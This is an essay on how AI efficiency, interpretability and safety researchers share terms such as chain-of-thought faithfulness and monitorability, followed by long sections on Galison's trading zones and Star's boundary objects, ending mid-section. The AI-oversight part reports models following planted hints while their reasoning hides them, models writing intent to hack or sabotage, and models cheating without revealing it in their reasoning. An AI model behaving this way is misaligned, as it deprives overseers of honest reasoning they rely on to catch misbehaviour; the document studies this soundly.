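# How separate research communities come to share a vocabulary for AI oversight

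## Three groups of researchers and the written reasoning they study

Faithfulness and monitorability are two properties of the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer. The text is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable to the degree that a human or machine reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour. Three research communities now use both words. One tries to make AI reasoning more efficient, another tries to explain why models behave as they do, and the third tries to prevent or catch harmful behaviour. Historians and sociologists of science have long asked what groups with different aims gain when they share a word, and how sharing it can mislead them. The question matters in practice because arguments that an AI system is safe increasingly rely on what people can read in its reasoning.

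### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, the model runs a long series of calculations through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers in these layers are called activations. Anyone with access to the model can record its activations, but working out what they represent is much harder.

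A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing each token. It can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result, taking that text back in as input, and continuing from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem. Researchers call the intermediate text the chain of thought. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique for getting better answers to hard questions, and although developers have trained models to produce it at length since late 2024, nobody designed it as a tool for oversight.

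The chain of thought turned out to be useful for oversight anyway, partly because of how these models work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the written text. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The record is still incomplete because a lot of computation stays in the activations, and the design does not guarantee that a human can understand what the model writes.

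Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the chain of thought is not graded. Korbak and colleagues compare this ungraded chain of thought to the model's activations. Training acts on both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer, so both can contain material that training would have discouraged in the answer itself, such as an intent to misbehave. The comparison is weaker when the reward also depends directly on the reasoning, most commonly through a bonus for brevity.

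### A hint in a medical question

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains an example that all three communities could use ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In a medical question, a 15-year-old who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic, develops rigid muscles and a temperature of 39.1°C after surgery. The right answer is dantrolene, the standard drug for a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia. The researchers added one misleading sentence to the question: "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as D. Cyproheptadine."

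They put the altered question to Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, and to a version they had trained to reason briefly. That training used only mathematics competition problems and gave one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the gap between the response's length and a target length stated in the prompt. Both models answered cyproheptadine. The original model's chain of thought gave the added hint as the reason for its answer. The brief version's chain of thought gave clinical reasons and did not mention the hint.

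Such a case is easy to construct. Doctors use cyproheptadine to treat serotonin syndrome, which sertraline can cause and which also produces fever and rigid muscles. A doctor who read only the short chain of thought would see an understandable mistake and no sign that a single sentence in the prompt had determined the answer.

Commercial models have behaved in much the same way. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both unmodified and with an added hint that bluntly named one option as correct. The models answered 86 to 92% of the unmodified questions correctly, but when the hint pointed to a wrong option, they chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while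 ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers counted mentions with a pattern-matching program, which can miss subtle ones, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. A user who states flatly that "the correct answer is option B" might also reasonably expect a model to go along with it, which excuses the changed answers more than the failure to mention the hint.

### What AI oversight covers

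The fullest recent account of AI oversight is *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They define oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties in an AI system, and divide it into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. They distinguish this from "scalable oversight", the harder problem of making oversight robust enough to train systems that outperform humans.

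Suppose a hospital wanted to use a model like the one in the example. Beforehand, an auditor would plant misleading hints in test questions and count how often the model followed them. Once the model was in use, a monitor would read its reasoning in each case and flag any where a stray remark seemed to be driving the recommendation. If a patient received the wrong drug, an investigator would read the logs to find out why. All three would probably consult the chain of thought early on, and in the brief version they would all find the same misleading clinical argument.

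AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary for general readers, lists the model's activations, its external actions and its messages to other AI systems as things to monitor alongside the chain of thought. For now, Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative of these signals. A few companies have begun to deploy simple detectors that read activations, but more experimental techniques for reading them are not ready for uses where safety depends on them. In a personal note published with the report, Taylor called the present state of oversight "not great, not terrible". The report sets out more than twenty ways in which current oversight could degrade, and concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes.

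### A cost, an explanation, a piece of evidence

Efficiency researchers want models to reason in fewer tokens, because each token takes time and computing power. *Free()* (2026), a paper on deleting redundant reasoning steps, reports that models use 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a single problem. Much of this reasoning seems to achieve little. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which reasoning models wrote tens or even hundreds of times more than ordinary models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain. It also reports that accuracy tends to rise with the length of the reasoning, peak, and then fall. If that is right, some reasoning could be shortened without losing accuracy, and shortening it may even improve accuracy.

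A good result in this community is the same accuracy from fewer tokens, less memory or a shorter wait. The community has its own meeting, the Workshop on Efficient Reasoning, which first ran at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and drew 275 submissions and more than 1,000 attendees. For the second edition, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2026, the organisers asked for methods that improve efficiency "without sacrificing accuracy, faithfulness, or robustness". Accuracy and token counts are far easier to report than faithfulness, however. By those two measures, the brief model in the medical example did well, because it made as many errors as the original but used fewer tokens, so it cost less to run.

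Interpretability researchers treat the chain of thought as a possible explanation and want to know whether it is correct. Some study a model's activations. Others study its inputs and outputs, and would test the clinical argument for cyproheptadine by deleting the hint and checking whether the answer went back to dantrolene. Afolabi and colleagues also ran a related test, in which they blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that a model's stated reasoning relied on. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they took as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who relied on all of them would often give the same answer with one missing.

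This community has at least two regular venues. BlackboxNLP is a workshop on interpreting language models that draws on linguistics, psychology and neuroscience as well as machine learning. The Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability focuses on what happens inside networks. The organisers of its 2025 edition used the newsletter *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates* (2025) to invite any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". Over 600 people attended that edition, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition at ICML 2026, another major machine-learning conference.

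A good result here is an explanation that holds up when researchers try to disprove it. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 shows why the field worries about this. Popular analysis methods can apparently produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The organisers set up a special track for papers that retest well-known findings with proper controls.

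Safety researchers read the chain of thought mainly for evidence of intent, much as a fraud investigator reads email. Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Because nobody can read millions of such texts, the monitor is usually a second AI model that flags suspicious cases for the developer to block or review. The text can be an incomplete account of the computation and still reveal enough to catch the behaviour in question.

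This group wants a monitor that catches misbehaviour they know is there, without too many false alarms, and preferably a score that a developer can act on. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to publish such scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Some of this research appears at the same conferences as everyone else's. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, was on the ICML programme in July 2026. Much of the rest comes out in company documents, reports from government institutes, and posts on forums such as LessWrong, where Taylor presented the AISI report.

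Safety researchers treat the medical hint as a stand-in for worse behaviour, such as plotting. The test appeals to them because the experimenters planted the hint themselves and so know what a monitor ought to find. In ordinary use nobody knows the cause in advance, and a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour may be very weak evidence that there was none. When AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, every model attempted to cheat, and the models often did not reason about it in their chains of thought.

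### The same words for different purposes

The three communities have reason to talk to each other. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalizing length, the efficiency researcher's basic tool, might lead models to skip important reasoning steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested that worry by training models with efficiency methods and measuring faithfulness and monitorability. Yannis Belkhiter and colleagues complained that efficient reasoning, mechanistic interpretability and AI safety each have their "own vocabulary and venues", and proposed a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, *Structuring Reasoning for Interpretability and Control*, as a place to build a shared vocabulary.

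Much of that vocabulary already exists, but there is less agreement on what using it commits a researcher to. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as distinct from faithfulness and leaves faithfulness to separate tests, whereas Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have proposed tests of faithfulness as a measurable proxy for monitorability. The original model in the medical example shows how the two can differ. Its chain of thought named the hint, which is enough for a monitor looking for hints. An interpretability researcher would still want to know whether it also gave a true account of everything else that went into choosing cyproheptadine.

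An efficiency researcher might report that a new training method halves the length of a model's written reasoning without reducing faithfulness. A safety researcher would recognise every word of that report but might not learn whether a monitor would still work.

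## Trading zones in physics: cooperation without agreed meanings

For more than a century, physicists have worked together while meaning different things by words as basic as "mass" and "electron". Peter Galison, a physicist and historian of science at Harvard, explains this cooperation with the idea of a trading zone, a setting in which groups with different aims and concepts cooperate locally without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean. The three communities that now share the word "faithfulness" may be in a trading zone, but Galison's cases suggest that a shared word is not enough to create one.

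### Four theories of the electron's mass

Galison started from a problem raised by Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn argued in the 1960s that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can restate both without loss. His standard example was mass, which is constant in Newton's physics but, as Kuhn read it, depends on speed in Einstein's. Kuhn held that the two concepts differ even at low speeds, where the measurements agree. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further and claimed that what looks like one experiment to measure mass is really two, one for each theory. If so, it is hard to see how a physicist who held one theory could ever lose an argument to a physicist who held the other.

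Galison's *Trading Zone* compares this with physics in the first years of the twentieth century, when four theorists had four different accounts of the electron. Max Abraham took it to be a rigid charged sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field but thought the sphere flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop the flattened electron from blowing apart. Albert Einstein ignored the electron's structure and began from how people measure time and distance with clocks and rulers.

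The experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and calculated their mass from how far the fields deflected them. All four theorists accepted that these results were relevant to their theories. When Kaufmann's data contradicted Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he still calculated predictions for it and designed a version of his own.

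So people who disagreed about what mass was could agree on what a mark on a photographic plate would mean for each of their theories. But Lorentz's theory and Einstein's predicted the same bending, so no experiment of this kind could decide between them, and their dispute over space and time had to be settled by other means.

### Why disunity might be a strength

Galison divides twentieth-century physics into theory, experiment and instrument-making. Each has its own journals, conferences, training and standards for a convincing demonstration. The three also change at different times. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison compares this to a brick wall with staggered joints, where a break in one layer sits against unbroken brick in the next. Physicists can therefore use familiar instruments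 to test an unfamiliar theory, and physics holds together because its parts do not all change at once.

This is plausible, and it fits physicists' experience of their field better than Kuhn's picture of total breaks does. But the evidence is a set of historical cases, and there is no unified physics to compare them with. Galison also does not think the three-way division is universal. It would make little sense for Galileo's time, or for Lord Kelvin, who was both a theorist and an experimenter.

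The division also made Kuhn's problem worse, as Galison (2010) recalls in *Trading with the Enemy*. He had wanted a picture of physics as solid as a stone wall, but ended up with "fragile, delaminating plywood". If theorists and experimenters read different journals and disagree about what exists and how to prove it, they meet Kuhn's criteria for separate communities. Incommensurability would then divide colleagues in the same building as well as physicists before and after a revolution.

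He found a solution in anthropology. In one Colombian valley, landowners thought of money as neutral and able to grow when invested. Some of the peasants who traded with them believed that if a godparent hid a banknote during a child's baptism, the note would receive the blessing and later come back to its owner, bringing other notes with it. Both groups could still buy and sell eggs with the same pesos, because they needed to agree on almost nothing except the price.

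### The radar laboratory

The Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to build radar around a new British device for generating microwaves. Its first sections matched the parts of a radar set, and physicists sat next to electrical engineers. One physicist there said the two groups had to share a room because seminars seldom went into enough detail and nobody read the reports.

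Neither group could do the work alone. Radio engineers knew how to design circuits from resistors, capacitors and wires, but microwaves are about as long as these components, so the energy radiates away and the usual calculations fail. Physicists could in principle use Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, to calculate the field everywhere inside a hollow metal pipe, but this was far too much work to repeat for every new part.

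The solution came from an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. To include a loudspeaker in a calculation, an engineer replaces it on paper with a few electrical components that respond to a signal in the same way, rather than modeling its moving cone. The theorist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues learned to do this for microwaves. They worked out the fields around a junction between pipes, kept only the relation between input and output, and found a simple circuit with the same relation. Engineers could then combine such circuits using algebra they already knew.

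Galison insists that this was not translation. Voltage and current had no straightforward meaning at these frequencies, and Schwinger's glossary paired newly calculated quantities with newly built hardware, neither of which had belonged to physics or radio engineering before. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, a summary of his book *Image and Logic*, Galison (1999) writes that the physicists supplied the vocabulary and the engineers supplied the grammar, the rules for combining the terms. By the end of the war the result was recognisable as a new field, "microwave physics", which students could soon learn without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers.

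The exchange also changed physics. Before the war, the quantum theory of electrons and light had been stuck because nobody could calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies. In 1947 Schwinger applied an approach he had used for the inside of microwave junctions. He combined the details he could not calculate into a few quantities and worked out only what an experiment could detect. This became part of renormalization, the method that lets physicists get finite predictions from the theory. The evidence for the link is partly Schwinger's later testimony, which Galison checks against his wartime work. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in Japan and reached a similar theory, also said that the radar work had helped him. Both men might have reached their theories without it, but the methods used in radar and renormalization closely resemble each other.

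### Simulating the hydrogen bomb

At Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, the designers of the hydrogen bomb could not solve the equations, and no laboratory could reproduce a temperature of a hundred million degrees. Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* describes how they came to rely on Monte Carlo, a third method alongside theory and experiment, which they named after the casino.

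The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis explained the Monte Carlo method with solitaire. The chance of winning a game is too hard to calculate, but anyone can estimate it by dealing many games and counting the wins. John von Neumann worked out how to treat neutrons the same way. The probability that a neutron travels a distance *d* without hitting anything is 10^(−*fd*), where *f* depends on the material. The computer picks a random number *r* between 0 and 1, sets it equal to that probability, and solves for the distance, *d* = −(log₁₀ *r*)/*f*. If *r* is 0.1, the neutron travels 1/*f* before it collides, and if *r* is 0.01, it travels twice as far. Further random numbers determine whether the collision absorbs the neutron, deflects it, or splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons. Tallying enough of these histories gives an estimate of how the material would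 behave.

Von Neumann's figures imply that one person would have needed 211 years to simulate the bomb once by hand. The people who did such calculations were mostly women, and their job title was "computer" before the word was used for the machine.

The random numbers were also a compromise. Von Neumann's method was to square an eight-digit number, keep the middle eight digits of the result, and repeat. Such a sequence is predictable, and he joked that people who produced random digits by arithmetic were living "in a state of sin". He required only that the digits be evenly spread and that nearby numbers be uncorrelated.

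The users of the method disagreed about what they were doing. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought nature itself was random and that a simulation was therefore closer to reality than any differential equation. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation saw the method as a kind of experiment, in some ways better than an ordinary one because the simulator controlled all the conditions. A Dr Howlett, who ran the computing service at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, saw it as one more numerical tool. The mathematician John Tukey reported that people tended to stop using it once it had shown them what was going on in a problem. In 1954 the applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called its random element "a nuisance and a necessary evil".

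They could still share the procedures. Galison writes that "practice proceeded while interpretation collapsed." At meetings from 1949 on, chemists, statisticians, bomb designers and pure mathematicians learned to generate usable random numbers, to reshape them to fit a problem, and to reduce the error in their estimates by sampling the important cases more heavily and then correcting for it.

The disagreements had practical consequences. Hammersley and Morton wanted to remove as much of the randomness as they could, which someone who shared King's view had no reason to do. Decades later, physicists were still arguing about whether a student who had "only" simulated an experiment deserved a doctorate. The results of the calculations mattered too. In 1950 they indicated that Edward Teller's original design for the bomb would fizzle. After Ulam and Teller found a different design in 1951, new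 simulations helped win over government advisers who had opposed the weapon on moral grounds.

By the 1960s, simulation had its own journals, experts and theorems, and people could make a career of it. But Galison (1999) writes in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of his book, that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted simulation specialists as their own.

### Jargon, pidgin and creole

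Galison borrows his terms for these stages from linguists who study contact languages, which form between groups. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin combines elements of at least two languages into a simplified language that has its own rules but no native speakers. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it.

In science, a shared vocabulary is a jargon if people from different groups cannot combine its terms by shared rules to reach new results that both groups accept. If they can, it is a pidgin, or a creole if newcomers can also train in the shared practice without first joining one of the parent fields. By this test, the equivalent circuits of 1943 were a pidgin, and the microwave electronics that students learned after the war was a creole.

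The smallest trading zone Galison describes consisted of one number. Around 1990, mathematicians were trying to count the curves of various types on a certain geometrical space, and had established that there were 2,875 of the first type and 609,250 of the second. Physicists working on string theory announced that there were 317,206,375 of the third, which they had calculated by methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible. Two Norwegian mathematicians had used a computer program to get 2,682,549,425, but when they corrected an error in the program, they got the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, as each side tried to learn what the other was doing.

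A pidgin often begins when one group simplifies its own language for outsiders. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea did this for their trading partners, and the colonial police later adopted and expanded the simplified language. Galison sees something similar in a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in the 1960s. The first volume gave experimenters rules for calculating what happens when particles collide, and the second gave theorists the proofs. A central symbol stood for the wave function of a single particle in the first volume and for an operator that creates and destroys particles in the second. Readers of either volume could still agree on how electrons scatter.

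A contact language does not always grow. Some pidgins that Koreans and Americans spoke during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped for a joint field called neutronics, but it more or less disappeared.

### Forced exchange and people who can talk to both sides

Some exchanges are coerced, and some succeed without producing a new language. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, a scholar of science and technology, account for both cases in *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise* (2007). They use the term "trading zone" only where communication is difficult, since groups that understand each other easily are simply trading. They then classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely or under coercion, and by whether their cultures eventually merge or stay distinct.

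| | Free cooperation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures merge** | Interlanguage: the groups build a new language, as in biochemistry | Subversive: one group's culture displaces the other's |
| **Cultures stay distinct** | Fractionated: the groups share an object, or rely on people who can speak the other side's language | Enforced: one group makes the other take part, as with galley slaves |

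Zones can move between these categories. The radar laboratory began under wartime pressure with two distinct cultures and ended with a common language. In the fractionated case, the shared objects are boundary objects, which groups use together but define differently.

The other way to run a fractionated zone depends on interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a specialty without being able to practise it. An American Scientist review (2008) of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* defines contributory expertise, by contrast, as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity. Collins developed the idea of interactional expertise from his years among gravitational-wave physicists. He proposed a test in which an outsider tries to pass as one of them in a conversation without mathematics or equipment. In *Interactional expertise as a third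 kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a person can learn a community's language without sharing the physical experience it grew out of.

Such people can be valuable. In the early years of magnetic resonance imaging, surgeons saw a lesion in some scans where an engineer would have recognised a fault caused by how the surgeons were using the machine. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to notice that the two groups were reading the same image differently. But Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complain that Collins stretches the category until it puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. The worry is reasonable, because someone who uses another field's words correctly in conversation can easily seem to understand the field, yet may still not know when its measurements fail.

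### Objections

The word "trade" suggests a voluntary bargain between equals, but scientific groups are often unequal. Galison replies that the weaker party can still change the stronger. Before the war, theoretical physicists had far more prestige than radio engineers, and they controlled the radar programme. Even so, the engineers' way of calculating ended up in the most abstract part of physics. Galison accepts that a powerful laboratory might set up an outpost that takes nothing from its surroundings, leaving little trade for the concept to explain. His example shows that a weaker group can influence a stronger one, but his reply relies heavily on that one well-chosen success, which gives little idea of how often the weaker group's contribution disappears.

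Other critics doubt the linguistics. The historian Jeff Hughes, one of the reviewers to whom Galison presented his book in 1999, found the comparison with pidgins and creoles "overstretched". Galison answers that it is more than a comparison. Algebra, computer code and circuit diagrams have their own rules of combination, so he sees no reason to deny that they are languages, and he is happy to speak of "wordless pidgins". That defence works well for equivalent circuits, where one can say whose terms and whose rules were mixed, but less well for a single disputed number, which has no grammar. The two-question test above is useful whether or not a circuit diagram is literally a language.

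The philosopher Alan Chalmers, another of the reviewers, pointed out that traders in a market need not share an aim, whereas physicists surely think they are contributing to the same enterprise. Galison replied that physicists often measure its progress differently. Accelerator builders point to higher energies, theorists to fewer fundamental entities, and experimenters to the amount of data they can process. He added a warning that applies to any word used in several fields: if one group shares a meaning with a second, the second with a third, and the third with a fourth, the first and fourth may still have no significant meaning in common.

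### How to recognise a trading zone

Galison applies the concept of a trading zone only to collaborations between distinct groups, because it would be useless if it covered every collaboration. Within each group, methods, values and standards of proof must tend to go together. In practice, this means looking for separate meetings, journals and training, and for people who would describe themselves as belonging to one group and not the other.

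Something specific also has to pass between the groups, such as a prediction, a measurement or a circuit, and they must agree on how to tell whether the exchange has worked. A good sign is that one side can be proved wrong by a standard both accept, as the Norwegian mathematicians were. A shared word is weak evidence of exchange if no claim that uses it could be shown to be wrong. In AI oversight, the misleading hint in the medical question is a more promising candidate for exchange than the word "faithfulness". Researchers from any of the three communities can count how often a model's reasoning mentions the hint and find mistakes in each other's counts, even if they disagree about what the counts measure.

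In a trading zone, there should also be a record of participants disagreeing about what the exchanged thing is while they continue to use it together, as the users of Monte Carlo did. If they agree about its meaning, this is ordinary collaboration. Another sign is material that one group has simplified for another by keeping the rules and leaving out the justifications, as in Bjorken and Drell's first volume.

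You can tell whether a trading zone is changing the groups by what they do later, back among their own colleagues. Schwinger's renormalization is the best example, because by then he was working on a problem that no radio engineer had asked him to solve. Later still, the shared practice may have its own jobs, journals and students.

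## Boundary objects: things that several groups use differently

A boundary object is something that several groups share, defined loosely when they use it together and strictly within each group. Hikers and geologists, for example, can use the same map to agree on which valley they mean, although the hikers want to know where to camp and the geologists want to know how old the rocks are. Groups in a trading zone may build a new language around such an object, or they may use it for decades without developing a new language.

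The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer developed the idea from the history of a zoology museum in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). Star had noticed that scientists often worked together well without agreeing. Many models of cooperation at the time assumed that agreement had to come first, she recalled in "This Is Not a Boundary Object" (2010; published in German in her collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, 2017). According to MacCallum and Naccarato (2019), in *Collaboration as Differentiation*, she also meant the concept to provoke AI researchers into reconsidering what counts as intelligence by looking at how people work together.

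### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She thought California's wildlife was disappearing and somebody ought to preserve and record it. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens herself. Her first director, Joseph Grinnell, needed her approval before sending anyone into the field.

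Darwin had said little about which forces in the environment drive natural selection. Grinnell wanted to develop a theory of how environments change and how those changes drive the evolution of the animals in them. He needed to know which species lived together in a particular place, at a particular season and time of day, and he needed comparable records from the same place decades later. No single scientist could collect all of this information.

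The amateur naturalists who did much of the collecting enjoyed camping and outwitting animals, but they also wanted to protect California's wildlife and be taken seriously by professional scientists. Trappers mostly wanted money. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained about two broken skulls and wrote that it was nearly impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. The university's administrators valued the museum as a source of prestige and donations. When the university president's letter of thanks dwelt on the money, Grinnell consoled Alexander that such men "don't know any better".

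Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to Grinnell's standard methods. He told collectors to number everything from one expedition in a single series, to give the altitude and county of each capture, to "attend minutely to proper punctuation", and to write full notes even when they seemed worthless. Anyone could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, let alone accepting Grinnell's. The instructions also had to be simple enough to follow at a campsite after a day of setting traps.

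The other part of the explanation is that the groups could use the same things for different purposes. A trapper could sell a bobcat skin, and a collector could feel that it helped to preserve a record of California. Grinnell and his colleagues used specimens and field notes to list the species found in each place. From these lists they mapped where each species' range ended, then compared those limits with maps of environmental conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Where the lines matched, that condition was a candidate for what kept the species from spreading further. All this depended on the specimens' labels, and a zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without one "is just dead meat".

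Star and Griesemer call their account suggestive and admit that it favours the managers, whose letters the university kept. The trapper with the broken skulls, for instance, is described only by someone who was annoyed with him. The museum also succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often groups share specimens and forms but still fail to cooperate.

### Four types

Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum, and did not think the list was complete.

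| Type | What it is | Example at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The store of specimens |
| Ideal type | A simplified, rather vague description that fits no single case exactly | The species |
| Coincident boundaries | Things with the same outline but different contents | Maps of California |
| Standardized form | A fixed format for sending information between scattered groups | The form a collector filled in after catching an animal |

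Groups that share a repository don't have to negotiate, because a visitor can borrow a drawer of mice without explaining why. The repository is useful only if its index works. Grinnell wrote that "any fact, specimen, or record left out of order is lost."

The maps are the clearest case of different contents inside a common outline. Collectors' maps looked like road maps and showed trails and campsites. The biologists shaded theirs into "life zones", an abstract ecological classification. Both kinds of map stopped at the state line, which suited a university that served the state, naturalists who loved it, and a director who wanted a manageable region to study. The state line is an odd boundary for an ecologist, since animals cross into Nevada, but it gave everyone a reason to take part.

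### Moving between the loose and the strict version

In the 2010 essay, Star describes the object as a set of working arrangements as much as a physical thing. It stays loosely defined between the groups. A group that needs it for its own work makes it more specific, while keeping it recognisable to the others. Groups that cooperate without agreeing go back and forth between the loose and specific versions, which Star calls "tacking", after the zigzag course of a boat sailing into the wind.

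At Berkeley, amateurs gave the museum specimens and received scientific classifications in return. A naturalist could send in "a bird from my ranch", a curator could compare it with others in the collection and assign it to a subspecies, and the naturalist could then use that name among fellow birdwatchers. If the classifications had not gone back to the amateurs, the curator's work would have stayed inside the museum, and the two groups would have had only the specimens in common.

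Star found an earlier case in the history of brain research. In the nineteenth century the British physiologist David Ferrier passed electric currents over the surface of monkeys' brains and mapped the functions of each area to the millimetre. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from his monkey map onto a drawing of the human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was a great success because doctors and physiologists could point to the drawing when they talked to each other, and could adapt it when they needed a real map for an operation or an experiment. Without that adaptation, the drawing was not accurate enough to guide surgery. Two groups can cooperate using a picture that is wrong, so their cooperation is not evidence that the picture is right.

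People also try to stop the movement. Administrators and regulators often try to "standardize and make equivalent" the loose and strict versions, Star writes in a passage of the 2010 essay quoted by Samuel Moore, a researcher on academic publishing. If they succeed, the boundary object becomes an ordinary standard. Katie King, a scholar of feminist methods, takes from Star a cycle in which some things don't fit the standard and the people left with them start making new boundary objects.

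Star had found such misfits in the records of Ferrier's time. Doctors gave the families of epileptic patients printed sheets for recording the time and symptoms of each seizure. Families added notes in the margins, such as that the patient had eaten too much hot soup or had gone out in the night air. The doctors filed the sheets and ignored these notes. The soup was probably irrelevant, but the doctors could not check this with a form that had spaces only for times and symptoms.

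### Is everything a boundary object?

Star writes that audiences repeatedly asked her what isn't a boundary object. The question is reasonable, because almost anything means different things to different people. In the abstract of the French version of her essay, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), she complains that users of the concept had concentrated on this flexibility of interpretation and often confused it with the movement between loose and strict versions of an object. She adds that the concept is not useful at every scale.

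Stoytcheva reports in *The American flag in context* that Star thought it uninteresting to call the flag a boundary object merely because people interpret it differently. Star would rather study the networks of people whose work the flag connects. A veteran and a protester may disagree completely about the flag without needing anything from each other. But a factory that sews flags and a military cemetery that orders them have to agree on sizes and delivery dates, whatever the flag means to them. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online introduction, quotes Star's phrase "information and work requirement" for what such groups have in common.

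The concept of a boundary object excludes symbols that people only interpret, and things that one group uses while another looks on. It also excludes anything that has the same strict definition everywhere, because nobody needs to move between versions of it. Something can be a boundary object at one time and not at another. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and co-author, writes in his preface to the German collection that for her the real question was "when" something is a boundary object.

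The label had spread before these restrictions appeared. Lee (2005), in *Between Chaos and Routine*, had already complained that researchers on collaborative work used it as a catch-all. She also noticed that the concept relies on the standard methods it was supposed to complement. Repositories need a standard index, standardized forms are standard by definition, and even a map depends on agreed ways of measuring. The concept is therefore hard to apply to a new collaboration, where the groups have not yet agreed on any standards.

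Lee spent more than 200 hours with one such group, a team designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. Educators, designers, a builder and outside scientists used sketches, tables and drafts to work out what the exhibition would be. She calls these "boundary negotiating artifacts", because people used them to argue about who would do what, and they often made little sense without someone there to explain them. The exhibition opened successfully, although the scientists never learned that three key members of the team belonged to a professional association that wanted scientists to have less say in exhibitions.

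Lee would also deny the label to some well-known examples. An earlier study by Beth Bechky found that workers who assembled semiconductor equipment could not understand the engineers' drawings until someone explained the drawings to them. On Lee's reading, a drawing is not a boundary object if it fails to give one group the information it needs. This is probably too strict, because Grinnell's collectors needed instruction too, but it is a useful reminder that a document does not necessarily connect two groups just because both have a copy.

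### Standardized packages in cancer research

The sociologist Joan Fujimura thought that the looseness of boundary objects helps groups work together but makes it harder for them to establish facts. In papers from 1988 and 1992, she examined how the oncogene theory of cancer came to dominate research so quickly. According to this theory, many cancers arise when certain normal genes mutate or become overactive. The theory spread together with recombinant DNA techniques, which are methods for cutting, copying and identifying genes. Laboratories could learn these techniques from manuals and carry them out with purchased materials.

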